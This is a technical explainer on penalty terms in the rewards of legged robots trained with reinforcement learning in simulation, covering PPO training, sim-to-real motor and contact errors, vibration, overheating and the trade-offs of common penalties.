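# Penalty terms in the rewards of legged robots trained in simulation

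## How a walking policy is trained in simulation

A legged robot walks by adjusting a dozen or more motorised joints together, many times a second, while its feet make and break contact with the ground. For decades engineers wrote the rules for this by hand. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings and a command into targets for the joints. The policy is trained in a physics simulator and then transferred to the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

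Designers specify good walking mainly through the reward. Its central part, the task reward, measures how well the robot achieves its goal, which is usually to follow a velocity command (a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate). Most of the other terms are penalty terms, which lower the reward for unwanted behavior, such as high motor torque or a foot that slides while it touches the ground.

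*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) traces attempts to learn gaits back more than two decades. The early ones adjusted a few parameters of a hand-written controller on the robot itself. Around 2017, several groups trained neural networks that made three-dimensional figures walk in simulation. In 2018, a simulation-trained policy ran on Minitaur, a quadruped with motors simple enough to describe by equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues ran one on ANYmal, a 32 kg quadruped with springs in its joints, and it followed commands more accurately than the robot's best existing controller. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym to run thousands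 of simulated robots at once on one graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's report *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the simulator's successor, which adds ready-made motor models and sensor simulation. Isaac Lab is now a common choice, and *Booster Lab* (2026) lists several packages for humanoids, including Humanoid-Gym, Booster Gym and TienKung-Lab. The usual quadrupeds are ANYmal and the cheaper A1, Go1 and Go2 from the Chinese firm Unitree. Among humanoids, Unitree's H1 and G1 and the Booster T1 appear often in papers from 2025 and 2026.

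### One control step

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy with typical settings for the Go1, which has twelve motorised joints. The network receives 48 numbers fifty times per simulated second. Twelve of them give the body's linear velocity, its rotation rates, the direction of gravity relative to the body (which reveals any tilt) and the velocity command, with three numbers for each. The other 36 are the angles and speeds of the twelve joints and the network's previous output.

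The network outputs twelve numbers, one for each joint. The software multiplies each number by 0.2 and adds the joint's angle in a normal standing pose to get the joint target. An untrained network with outputs near zero therefore makes the robot stand and move only slightly. Larger robots use the same scheme with more joints. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) trains policies for seven robots, with 12 outputs for each quadruped, 19 for the H1 and 37 for the G1. For rough ground, it adds 187 measurements of terrain height to the inputs.

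A joint target is an angle, and a motor needs a torque. A spring-damper rule, which engineers call a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, makes the conversion:

torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The first part acts as a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second as a damper that resists motion. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set kp to 20 and kd to 0.5, so a joint at rest 0.1 radian short of its target receives a torque of 2 newton-metres. This spring is soft enough that a loaded leg will often not reach its target. Hwangbo and colleagues chose soft gains on purpose. A policy trained with them accounts for the position error in advance and uses it to press on the ground, so the target serves to set the force more than to specify where the leg will go. They also preferred position targets to direct torque commands because an untrained torque policy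 mostly makes the robot fall over, which produces little useful experience.

Once the targets are set, the simulator advances the physics in steps shorter than the control step. For the Go1, each physics step lasts 0.002 seconds, so there are ten per control step; Rudin and colleagues used four steps of 0.005 seconds each. At the end of the control step, the program computes the reward and passes the new readings to the network, and the loop starts again.

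### The reward as a weighted sum

Designers almost always build the reward by addition:

r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Each rᵢ measures one quantity, and its weight wᵢ fixes how much that quantity counts and whether it adds or subtracts. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, two of which pay for following the command. The usual term for speed is

exp(−4e²)

where e is the difference between commanded and actual speed in metres per second. (Sabatini and colleagues write it as exp(−e²/σ²) with σ = 0.5, which is the same function.) The term pays 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 for an error of 0.25 m/s, 0.37 for 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for 1 m/s. A second term of the same shape, commonly with half the weight, covers the turning rate.

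However well the robot walks, the velocity-tracking term never exceeds its weight, while a penalty on a squared quantity can grow without limit. The reward curve is steepest at an error of about 0.35 m/s and nearly flat at both ends, so a robot that is far too slow gains little by speeding up slightly, and eliminating the last 0.1 m/s of error adds only about 4 per cent of the maximum reward. A robot that stands still under a command of 0.5 m/s receives 37 per cent of the maximum.

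Dowdy and Chagas Vaz leave out the square, as do Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. The resulting function, exp(−e), still gives a reward of 0.37 at an error of 1 m/s, and it stays steep as the error approaches zero. A penalty weight that works with one form may be too large or too small with the other. Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the length of the control step, so weights copied from one paper to another may need rescaling.

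With the weights that Sabatini and colleagues list for ANYmal, a robot walking 0.2 m/s too slowly receives 0.85 from the speed term. The penalty on abrupt actions is −0.01 times the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs. If all twelve outputs change by 0.5 in one step, that sum is 3 and the penalty reduces the reward by 0.03, to 0.82 before the remaining terms.

The program uses the reward only during training, so the reward's terms can include quantities that the simulator computes exactly but the policy never receives. Sabatini and colleagues compute foot slip from each foot's true contact force and horizontal speed, neither of which is an input to the policy.

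### From single rewards to a better policy

The training program does not maximise the reward of each step separately. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a reward 1.4 seconds ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. Hwangbo and colleagues used 0.9988 with shorter steps, which gives a half-life of 5.77 seconds. A half-life of about 2 seconds gave almost equal performance but a less natural standing posture. An awkward, heavily penalized step can still increase the return if it prevents a fall, because a fall ends the episode and the robot collects no further reward.

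To find actions that improve the return, the program varies them at random. During training, the policy network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each joint, and the program draws the joint's target from that curve. A second network, the critic, predicts the return to expect from each situation. The program compares what followed each draw with that prediction, then slightly adjusts the policy network's internal parameters to make draws with better-than-predicted results more probable and the others less so. This method is called policy-gradient training, and its standard version for legged robots is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much any single update can change the policy.

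PPO learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced and discards it after the update, so it needs a lot of data, which parallel simulation supplies. For their rough-terrain policy, Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of the robot, each with its own random commands. After every 24 control steps, about half a second of simulated time, the program pooled the 98,304 samples and updated the copies' shared policy. It made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes of real time. Each copy walked for 12 simulated minutes, for a total of about 34 days across all copies. Training on flat ground took under four minutes. Adding robots helps only up to a point. With the number of samples per update held constant, more robots means fewer steps from each, and learning suffered when each robot contributed fewer than about 25 steps per update.

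Other algorithms store old experience and reuse it. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues used two of them to train walking policies for the G1 and T1 in 15 minutes on a single GPU, faster than PPO on the same tasks (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). Sabatini and colleagues matched PPO's scores with a related method, using rewards that others had designed for PPO, but training took more wall-clock time. PPO remains the default. Training speed matters to whoever writes the reward, because testing a changed weight normally requires another training run.

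### What the simulator gets wrong

Hwangbo and colleagues note that learning a complex skill on a physical robot typically takes weeks or months of running time. A half-trained policy can also damage an expensive machine with sudden, violent movements. A simulated robot can fall a million times without damage, but its policy adapts to the simulator, which is inaccurate in places.

The simulator models the rigid parts of the body well, and most of its errors are at the joints and feet. Several layers of software, a current controller, gears and sometimes a spring lie between a joint target and the resulting torque, and each adds delay or distortion that the spring-damper formula ignores. After policies trained with simpler motor models fell at the first step, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the formula during training with a small neural network fitted to less than four minutes of measurements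 from the real motors. Rudin and colleagues did the same, as did Dowdy and Chagas Vaz.

Contact with the ground is also difficult to simulate. Ha and colleagues explain that early simulators treated the ground as springs and dampers. Feet sank into it unless the springs were very stiff, and stiff springs required very small time steps, which slowed the simulation. Newer programs compute rigid contact with a friction limit, which is fast enough for training, but a policy can still exploit unrealistic impacts if the reward does not discourage them. The simulated robot's masses can also be wrong. Hwangbo and colleagues expected the masses from ANYmal's design drawings to be off by up to 20 per cent because the drawings left out cables and electronics.

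Better models remove some of these errors. Engineers handle the rest with domain randomisation. They vary friction, mass, motor strength and other properties from one simulated robot to the next, add noise to the sensor readings, and push the robots at intervals. The policy does not receive the friction coefficient as an input, so it has to learn a way of walking that earns a good return across the whole range. If the real robot's properties are within that range, the policy should work on it. The table gives the ranges that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal C, Escontrela and colleagues for the A1, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz for the Go1.

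| Property | ANYmal C (2021) | Unitree A1 (2022) | Unitree Go1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.35 to 1.65 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Mass | – | body, −1 to +1 kg | each link, 0.8 to 1.3 times nominal |
| Motor gains | – | 0.85 to 1.15 times nominal | – |
| Pushes (sudden change in body speed) | up to 1 m/s, every 10 s | up to 1.3 m/s, at random intervals | up to 1 m/s, every 10 to 15 s |

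Seo and colleagues also randomise the delay between the policy's output and its effect. Wide randomisation ranges slow learning and lead to cautious movement rather than the best possible performance on any one machine. They also don't cover every error. Rudin and colleagues trained with noise of up to 10 cm on the terrain heights, but the map that ANYmal built from its laser scanner was poor enough at high speed that they capped the commanded speed of the real robot at 0.6 m/s.

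### Cost of transport

The total reward is no use for comparing two policies that trained on different rewards, since each reward has its own scale. Researchers therefore also report measures from outside the reward. One is the tracking error in metres per second. Another is the cost of transport, which expresses how much energy travel takes:

cost of transport = power / (weight × speed)

Weight here is a force in newtons, so the units cancel and small robots can be compared with large ones. Escontrela and colleagues calculate power by multiplying each motor's torque by its joint speed and summing over all motors, counting each motor only while it does positive work. A 32 kg robot weighs about 314 newtons, so if its joints deliver 100 watts at 1 m/s, its cost of transport is 100 / (314 × 1), or about 0.32.

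In this mechanical version, the power is zero when a motor holds a knee bent, because the motor exerts torque without moving. But the motor still draws current and heats up. A figure computed from battery power includes that loss, so it will be higher for the same gait.

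## What goes wrong when the reward asks only for speed

Escontrela and colleagues trained one policy for a simulated A1 with the task reward alone, and another with 13 hand-designed terms added, modelled on the reward of Rudin and colleagues. Most of these terms penalize quantities such as motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt actions, body tilt and hard contacts. A third policy learned its style from recordings of a dog. The table gives the average speed and mechanical cost of transport for the first two policies.

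| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task reward only | Speed, 13 terms added | Cost of transport, task reward only | Cost of transport, 13 terms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 14.03 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 8.00 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 6.05 | 1.40 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 5.18 | 1.41 |

The policy without penalties follows the commanded speed more closely. Its average speed is never off by more than 0.02 m/s, while the policy with penalties overshoots by 0.07 or 0.08 m/s at three of the four commanded speeds. But the policy without penalties uses 3.7 to 9.1 times as much mechanical energy to cover the same distance. It moves by vibrating its legs at high speed and with large torques, and its feet hammer the ground.

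The cost of transport of the robot rewarded only for speed falls as the commanded speed rises, because the robot already uses so much power at the slowest command. Multiplying cost of transport by speed and body weight gives the power. For a 12 kg robot, about the mass of the A1, this is roughly 690 watts at the slowest command and 980 at the fastest. The robot goes nearly four times as fast for only about 40 per cent more power, so most of the power must go into vibration that hardly depends on the speed of travel. With the 13 added terms, power rises from about 75 to 280 watts, roughly in proportion to speed.

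All these figures come from simulation. Escontrela and colleagues expected the vibrating policy to fail on a real robot because of its torques and joint speeds in the simulator. They judged it too violent to run on one, so nobody measured how it would fail.

### How vibration earns a high reward

Escontrela and colleagues describe the vibration but do not explain how training produced it. Given how PPO works, it probably developed as follows. At first the robot only stands, and PPO's random variation makes its joints jitter. Because the feet are on the ground, each jerk of a leg pushes the body slightly. When a push happens to be in the right direction, the speed error shrinks, and the next update makes that jerk more likely.

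A proper stride is much harder to find by accident. The robot has to shift its weight, lift a foot, swing it forward and put it down in a useful place. This takes a dozen or more control steps, and most early attempts end in a fall. Training can therefore gradually refine the jitter long before the robot first takes a proper stride.

Vibration may also earn more of the speed reward than an ordinary gait. The program computes the reward at every control step from the speed at that moment, and in an ordinary gait the body speeds up and slows down within each stride. Hwangbo and colleagues note that this oscillation is well known in legged systems, including humans. If the average speed matches the target but the speed swings by 0.1 m/s to either side, the robot loses about 6 per cent of the speed reward under exp(−e), the form that Escontrela and colleagues use, where e is the size of the speed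 error in m/s. Under exp(−4e²) it would lose about 2 per cent. Many small pushes per second can keep the body's speed steadier than a few large ones, and so avoid some of that loss.

The task reward does not include effort. Two gaits with the same speed errors receive the same return even if one uses nine times the energy, so the updates do not push the policy towards the lower-energy gait. In this experiment, that gait would even have received less reward. At a command of 0.8 m/s, its average error of 0.08 m/s is worth 0.92 of the maximum speed reward, while the other gait's error of 0.02 m/s is worth 0.98.

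### Why a real motor cannot follow

The A1 policy sets new joint targets 30 times a second, so it can command at most 15 back-and-forth cycles per second. A joint that swings smoothly by an angle A to either side, f times a second, reaches these peak values:

speed = 2πf × A

acceleration = (2πf)² × A

A joint that swings 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) to either side of its midpoint at 15 cycles per second reaches a speed of 9.4 rad/s and an acceleration of 890 rad/s². The same swing at a walking rhythm of 2 cycles per second reaches only 1.3 rad/s and 16 rad/s². Acceleration and the torque needed to produce it grow with the square of the frequency, here by a factor of 56. The joints of Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal have a maximum speed of 12 rad/s and a maximum torque of 40 newton-metres. A slightly larger swing at 15 cycles per second would exceed that speed.

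Delay also makes the vibration hard to reproduce on a real robot. A lag of 10 milliseconds shifts a rhythm of 2 cycles per second by 7 degrees of its cycle, which a walking robot can tolerate. The same lag shifts a rhythm of 15 cycles per second by 54 degrees, and a lag of 33 milliseconds shifts it by half a cycle, so the motor pushes when it should pull. Springs in the joints, like ANYmal's, add to the problem because they limit how quickly the joint can change its force, as Ha and colleagues explain. The A1, which belongs to a newer generation, has low gear ratios and no such springs, so its motors can change force faster and could probably reproduce more of the vibration. The vibration could eventually overheat the motors, because the heat in their windings grows with the square of the torque, or break the gears through repeated impacts.

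### Omitted costs and simulator errors

A reward is under-specified when it leaves out things the designer cares about, so that unwanted behavior can score well. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small humanoid to play one-against-one soccer. When they trained it from scratch and rewarded only goals, it learned to roll along the ground to the ball and knock it in with a leg. Rolling is physically possible, but the designers wanted the robot to walk and had not put that into the reward. They first tried to correct this by adding a penalty for lying on the ground and rewards for moving forward and towards the ball, but the robot then got up and stood still.

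A simulator error is a different fault, in which a behavior scores well because the simulator computes something that would not happen on the robot, such as a motor that delivers any torque instantly or an impact that propels the body more than a real impact would. The policy will still fail on the robot even if the reward is complete.

The reward for the vibrating A1 omitted energy and impact, and Escontrela and colleagues also attribute the gait to inaccurate simulator dynamics. Even in a perfect simulator, a policy trained on speed alone could settle on any wasteful gait the motors could produce. With penalties but a poor motor model, the vibration might disappear in simulation while the policy still relied on motors that respond instantly. Domain randomisation does not necessarily help with this, and Escontrela and colleagues did not include motor delay in theirs.

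### The same reward with three motor models

Hwangbo and colleagues isolated the simulator's share of the problem. They trained policies for ANYmal with one procedure and changed only the model of the motors:

- The ideal model has no delay and delivers any commanded torque at once.
- The analytical model runs the motor's actual control code, with physical parameters from experiments and design drawings. The researchers adjusted delay, damping and friction by hand to match measured torques, and spent more than a week on it without much success.
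- The learned model, the small network fitted to motor measurements, predicts the torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target, now and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

On the robot, the policies trained with the ideal and analytical models shook their limbs violently and fell before completing a step. The policy trained with the learned model walked for five minutes under random commands without a failure. Hwangbo and colleagues attributed the shaking to delays that the other two models probably misrepresented. Delay in these motors is hard to capture in a formula because the spring's response speed depends on the size of the movement.

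Their torque measurements support this. On data not used for fitting, the learned model was wrong by 0.740 newton-metres on average and the ideal model by 3.55. On data from the trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.966 and 5.74. The robot used 8.23 newton-metres on average in a separate walking test, so the ideal model's error is large relative to the torque the robot needs to hold itself up.

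The training procedure included a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output, but the two failed policies still shook. The penalty makes the commands smoother in simulation, but it can't compensate for a motor that responds to them late. A learned motor model can also go wrong. Hwangbo and colleagues collected their data by moving the feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles per second, and found that when the range of frequencies was too narrow, the fitted network produced unnatural oscillations even in simulation.

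Some robots can do without a learned motor model. Haarnoja and colleagues fitted five parameters of a simple motor model to measurements from a servo motor, and their policies transferred to the robot. They also randomised observation delays between 10 and 50 milliseconds and smoothed the network's outputs with a filter that passes only a fifth of each new command. Without the randomisation and random pushes, the robot fell every step or two. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) managed without randomising the robot's physics, using a simulator that included the measured noise and delay of the sensors and motors. ANYmal's springs probably made its motors unusually hard to model.

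### Wear and breakage

Cassie is a two-legged robot about a metre tall that weighs 31 kg, most of it in the pelvis. Xie and colleagues first trained it to imitate walking and stepping motions based on an older controller. One policy stepped in place successfully, but the robot's pelvis shook, both in simulation and on the hardware. The shaking did not hurt performance in simulation, but it caused excessive wear on the real robot.

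The researchers replaced the reward with one based half on a low rotation rate of the pelvis and half on matching the commanded speed. When they trained the old policy further with a commanded speed of zero, the robot learned to stand still, which fully satisfies both halves, because the new reward did not include stepping. They then trained on the same reward again while keeping the policy similar to the old one on 3,000 examples of its behavior, and Cassie stepped in place with a much steadier pelvis. In a later round, they rewarded only low joint accelerations and used examples from the previous policy in the same way. The real robot's feet then landed more softly and quietly, although the reward had no term for contact.

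The soccer robot, a Robotis OP3 that is 51 cm tall and weighs 3.5 kg, broke when impacts from its fast steps and kicks stripped the gears in its knees. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty on knee torque peaks above 5 newton-metres, summed over time. Their motor model could deliver at most 4.1 newton-metres, so peaks above 5 must come mainly from the feet hitting the ground or the ball. A penalty on the motor's own torque would have missed them.

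The same robot tended to lean forward as it walked. This made it faster in simulation, but on the real pitch it often fell. The researchers added a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. With both terms, the robot rarely broke its knee gears and still walked almost three times as fast as it did with the manufacturer's controller (0.57 m/s against 0.20 m/s).

This is good evidence that the terms were compatible with fast movement, but weaker evidence of how much damage each prevented, because Haarnoja and colleagues give no breakage counts. They also fitted bumpers, replaced the forearms and modified the hips to reduce fatigue breakages, and the hip joints still worked loose quickly. The new terms also did not correct the motor model, in which a servo always delivers the torque its controller requests. The robot's behavior remained so sensitive to battery charge that each charge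 lasted only 5 to 10 minutes of play.

### Overheating

Overheating can stop a robot that otherwise walks well. The robot's low-level protection intervenes above a set temperature, and sustained overheating can damage the hardware, according to *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026). In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2 walk at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back. Under a typical learned policy, it shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km because a motor had reached about 86 °C.

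That policy's reward already penalised joint power and uneven power between joints, but neither penalty prevented the shutdown. The robot stops when any one motor is too hot, whereas an energy penalty adds up all twelve. If every motor exerts 5 newton-metres, the squared torques, which determine most of the heat, sum to 300. If one motor exerts 12 newton-metres and the other eleven about 3.8 each, the sum is again 300. A penalty on summed squared torque is therefore the same for both gaits, but the motor exerting 12 newton-metres produces almost six times as much heat as any motor in the first gait.

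Penalising temperature directly is difficult because motors warm up slowly. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, which is longer than a typical training episode. If the robot kept walking, the same 10 watts would eventually raise the motor's temperature by about 20 degrees. The researchers therefore fitted a thermal model to the robot. The model uses the average torques and joint speeds over about the last second to predict the temperature at which each motor would settle. A new penalty depends mainly on the highest of these temperatures. The policy receives no temperature readings.

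With this penalty the Go2 walked 10 km in 174 minutes before its battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the limit. The room was also warmer than in the first test (26 °C rather than 22 °C), so the comparison understates the improvement. But the thermal penalty was not the only change. Ségas and colleagues also removed the two power penalties and a third penalty on body height, which the thermal penalty had made redundant. The robot now stood taller on straighter legs, which reduces the load on the lower-leg motors.

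Overheating also occurs with controllers that were not learned and in joints that are not used for walking. Ségas and colleagues found that the Go2, running Unitree's own controller and carrying no load, also shut down from heat after about two hours, with charge left in its battery. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built a walking robot of the Disney snowman, whose small neck motors hold up a large head inside a costume. The neck often overheated in early experiments, so they added the motor temperatures to the policy's inputs and penalized motors for warming too fast as they neared their maximum temperature.

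### Telling the faults apart

An engineer who sees bad movement on the robot can first check whether it also appears in simulation. Cassie's pelvis shook both in simulation and on the robot, so the simulator had predicted the motion correctly and the reward had failed to penalise it. When the simulated robot walks smoothly but the real one shakes or falls at once, the motor or contact model is the first thing to check. Falls that begin only with a low battery or on a slippery floor also suggest a fault in the simulator, or a randomisation range that is too narrow.

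If a policy looks too dangerous to run on the robot, the engineer can record the simulated torques and joint speeds and compare them with the limits in the motors' data sheet. If the values exceed those limits, the simulator is allowing movements the real motors cannot make. If they stay within the limits but the gait is harsh or wasteful, a missing penalty is the more likely cause. This check does not reveal delay, because a motor can be strong enough for a movement and still respond too late.

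A more informative test is to change the simulator and keep the reward. The engineer adds 10 or 20 milliseconds of motor delay, shortens the physics step or softens the ground, and then trains again. If the vibration disappears, it depended on the old physics, and if it comes back, the reward needs another term. The policy has to be retrained because one trained without delay may fail under it for reasons unrelated to the vibration.

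The engineer can also test the motor model directly by sending a series of joint targets to a real motor and comparing the measured torque with the model's prediction. The targets should come from the trained policy, because Hwangbo and colleagues tested two models this way and both had larger errors on the trained policy's movements than on the original data.

Damage that appears after minutes or weeks usually means that the reward is missing a penalty. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on episodes of at most six seconds, and ordinary simulators don't model heating or wear. But they usually do compute the quantities that cause the damage, such as torque and impact, so a penalty can use them.

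Engineers often compensate for a simulator error with a reward term. The soccer robot could lean forward and stay on its feet in simulation but not in reality, so a reward for staying upright kept the policy away from postures in which the two differed. Adding the term was quicker than finding the error, but it gave up some speed that a more accurate simulator might have shown to be safe. Simulator errors can also distort a penalty. Müller and colleagues penalised sudden changes in foot speed to quieten Olaf's steps, but had to cap the term because the physics engine sometimes produced very large changes at contact, which could have destabilised the critic's training.

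## Choosing the penalty terms

Once engineers have traced a fault to the reward, they usually penalize a quantity that is large during the fault and small during good walking. The table lists the common choices. Each formula gives the penalty before weighting, and the sums run over the joints or the feet.

| Penalty | Formula | Sign that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Σ τ² | Hot motors, a deep crouch |
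| Joint speed | Σ q̇² | Legs that flail |
| Joint acceleration | Σ q̈² | Vibration, rattling gears |
| Action rate | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Joint targets that jump at every control step |
| Second difference of the action | Σ (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)² | Joint targets that keep reversing |
| Foot slip | Σ c × horizontal foot speed | Skating feet, worn soles |
| Body tilt | gₓ² + g_y² | A steady lean |
| Vertical speed | v_z² | A bouncing body |
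| Roll and pitch rates | ωₓ² + ω_y² | A rocking or shaking body |
| Joint limits | Σ angle beyond the limit | Joints that hit their stops |
| Torque limits | Σ torque demanded beyond what the motor delivers | Motors at their maximum |
| Unwanted contacts | Number of body parts touching something | Scraping knees and shins |
| Contact force | Σ force above a threshold | Loud steps, broken gears |
| Landing speed | Σ (vertical foot speed at touchdown)² | Stamping feet |

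Here τ is torque, q̇ and q̈ are joint speed and acceleration, and a is the network's output at each control step. The contact indicator c is 1 while a foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The vector g has length 1 and gives the direction of gravity relative to the body, so its horizontal parts gₓ and g_y are zero when the body is level. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* has functions for all of these penalties except those on the second difference, foot slip and landing speed.

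### Torque, acceleration and action rate

The torque penalty uses squared torque to match the heat in a motor's windings, so it differs from a penalty on mechanical energy. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) trained a quadruped with driven wheels on its feet to keep both squared torque and mechanical cost of transport low. It learned to drive on flat ground and step where the ground was uneven. In a long trial in Zurich, its mechanical cost of transport was 53 per cent lower than an ordinary ANYmal's, but the squared torque in its leg joints was only 16 per cent lower. The wheeled robot was also about 12 kg heavier. While it drives, its legs do almost no mechanical work but still need torque to hold up the body.

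If the torque penalty is too strong, the robot saves torque by keeping its legs straight even where it should bend them. It also climbs less readily and may not push hard enough to recover from a shove.

Designers often penalise torque, acceleration and action rate together. Each penalty makes movement gentler in a different way, as two movements of a Go1 knee illustrate. In the first, the knee slowly straightens by 0.5 radian in one second while bearing 20 newton-metres. In the second, the leg is in the air and the knee vibrates 12.5 times a second, by 0.02 radian to either side, which takes about 2 newton-metres in a light leg. The table gives the peak penalties for that one joint, using the motor settings of Dowdy and Chagas Vaz and the weights that Sabatini and colleagues list for the Go1.

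| Penalty | Slow, heavy push | Fast, light vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Acceleration | almost 0 | 0.004 |
| Action rate | 0.00003 | 0.004 |

The torque penalty is a hundred times larger for the push than for the vibration, while the other two penalties are far larger for the vibration. To stop the vibration with the torque penalty alone, a designer would have to raise its weight about fivefold to match the acceleration penalty. The penalty for the push would then be 0.4 at every control step, more than a quarter of the 1.5 that the robot can receive for following the commanded speed, and the robot would probably stop climbing before the vibration disappeared.

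Acceleration and action rate agree in this example because the leg is free to move. When a foot is planted, the policy can alternate its outputs rapidly while the ground holds the leg almost still. The force on the ground fluctuates and the gears rattle, but the joints barely accelerate, so only the action-rate penalty is large. When a foot strikes the ground, the impact suddenly accelerates the joints even if the outputs have not changed, so only the acceleration penalty increases.

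An acceleration penalty that is too strong discourages the quick step that prevents a fall, and an excessive action-rate penalty makes the robot slow to react to pushes and new commands. However, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report better performance at high commanded speeds with higher weights than earlier work used for action smoothness and for keeping joints near their standing angles.

A penalty on joint speed suits a robot whose legs flail, or whose motors run close to their speed limit. It also penalizes walking, because while a foot is on the ground, the leg has to swing backwards relative to the body as fast as the body moves forwards. With a leg 0.3 m long, walking at 1 m/s requires about 3.3 rad/s at the hip. If the penalty's weight is too high, the robot walks more slowly than commanded.

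The second difference measures how sharply the output changes direction. If the output rises by the same amount at every step, as in a smooth swing of the leg, the action-rate penalty is positive but the second difference is zero. At 50 control steps per second, an oscillation at 12.5 cycles per second has an action-rate penalty 32 times as large as one of the same size at 2 cycles per second. For the second difference the factor is about 1,000, so a designer can suppress vibration with less effect on the stride. However, a strong penalty also delays sudden corrective steps, because they involve sharp changes. The formula also needs the last two outputs, but policies often receive only the last one, as the Go1's does. The critic then has to predict a penalty from incomplete information, unless the designer adds the older output to its inputs.

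### Slipping feet

A foot that slides while it carries weight wears out its sole, and the movement depends on the simulator modeling friction correctly. Slip also interferes with the robot's estimate of its own speed, which often assumes that a foot on the ground is stationary. Lee and colleagues stopped using a conventional estimator because they found that such estimators often make large errors when a wheel slips.

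Sabatini and colleagues count a foot as touching the ground if the contact force has exceeded 1 newton at any point in the sensor's recent history. The penalty is the foot's horizontal speed, regardless of the load on it. A foot that brushes the ground in mid-swing therefore incurs a larger penalty than a loaded foot that slides slowly, which encourages the robot to lift its feet clear. If the penalty is too strong, the robot can reduce it by taking very short steps, by stamping so that each foot grips at once, or by standing still.

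A slip penalty is more likely to make the robot stand still on ice. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the ground can push the robot horizontally with at most a tenth of its weight, so the robot cannot accelerate at more than about 1 m/s², and some slipping is hard to avoid. Standing still under a command of 0.5 m/s already earns 0.37 of a possible 1 for speed, so walking earns less than standing still once the slip penalty exceeds 0.63. At a slip weight of 0.25, which Sabatini and colleagues use for the H1, the feet would have to slide at a combined 2.5 m/s to reach that penalty. At a weight of 1, two feet sliding at just over 0.3 m/s each would be enough to make the robot stop.

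This can happen only if the training includes ice. The friction ranges given earlier start at 0.35 or higher, so those policies never train on it. On a real frozen path, they would walk as they learned to on better ground, however large the slip penalty was. To prepare a robot for ice, the designer has to include low friction in the training and set the slip weight low enough, at least on slippery ground, that the robot still gains by moving.

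### Tilting, bouncing and rocking

A tilt penalty suits a robot that leans steadily forwards or to one side, like the soccer robot that fell on the real pitch. For a tilt angle α, the penalty gₓ² + g_y² equals sin² α, so before weighting it is only 0.008 at 5 degrees and 0.18 at 25 degrees.

On a slope, this penalty affects quadrupeds more than humanoids, which stand upright anyway. A quadruped's body normally follows the ground, so on a 25-degree slope it incurs the full 0.18 at every step. At a weight of 5, the penalty is 0.89, which nearly cancels a speed reward of 1. To keep its body level, a quadruped with 0.4 m between its front and rear feet would have to hold its uphill legs about 0.19 m shorter than its downhill ones. It would climb in a crouch, with high torque in the bent knees.

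Rudin and colleagues trained one ANYmal policy on flat ground, stairs and slopes of up to 25 degrees without a tilt term in the reward. Sabatini and colleagues also leave the term out for quadrupeds on rough ground but include it for the H1. A tilt term doesn't always prevent climbing. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's Go1 walked up a steeply inclined pallet despite a tilt weight of −5, though their speed weight was 5, so the penalty was proportionally smaller than −5 suggests. A designer who wants a robot to climb slopes and keep its body steady can measure tilt relative to the ground surface instead of gravity.

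The vertical-speed penalty stops a robot from bouncing, which wastes energy and leads to hard landings. But a robot needs vertical speed to climb stairs. Rudin and colleagues trained robots on stairs with steps as steep as 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep, where a robot that moves forwards at 0.75 m/s rises at 0.5 m/s. With their weight of −4, the penalty is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which cancels the whole speed reward. The robot would earn more, 0.1, by standing at the bottom. It would earn the most from these two terms, 0.34, by climbing at a forward speed of about 0.46 m/s.

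In the simulated tests, the policy climbed stairs of this height nearly every time when commanded to move at 0.75 m/s. A test counted as a success if the robot crossed without its body touching anything, so a robot that slowed down would still pass. A large vertical-speed penalty probably slows climbing before it causes failures, so the designer should check the speed error on stairs.

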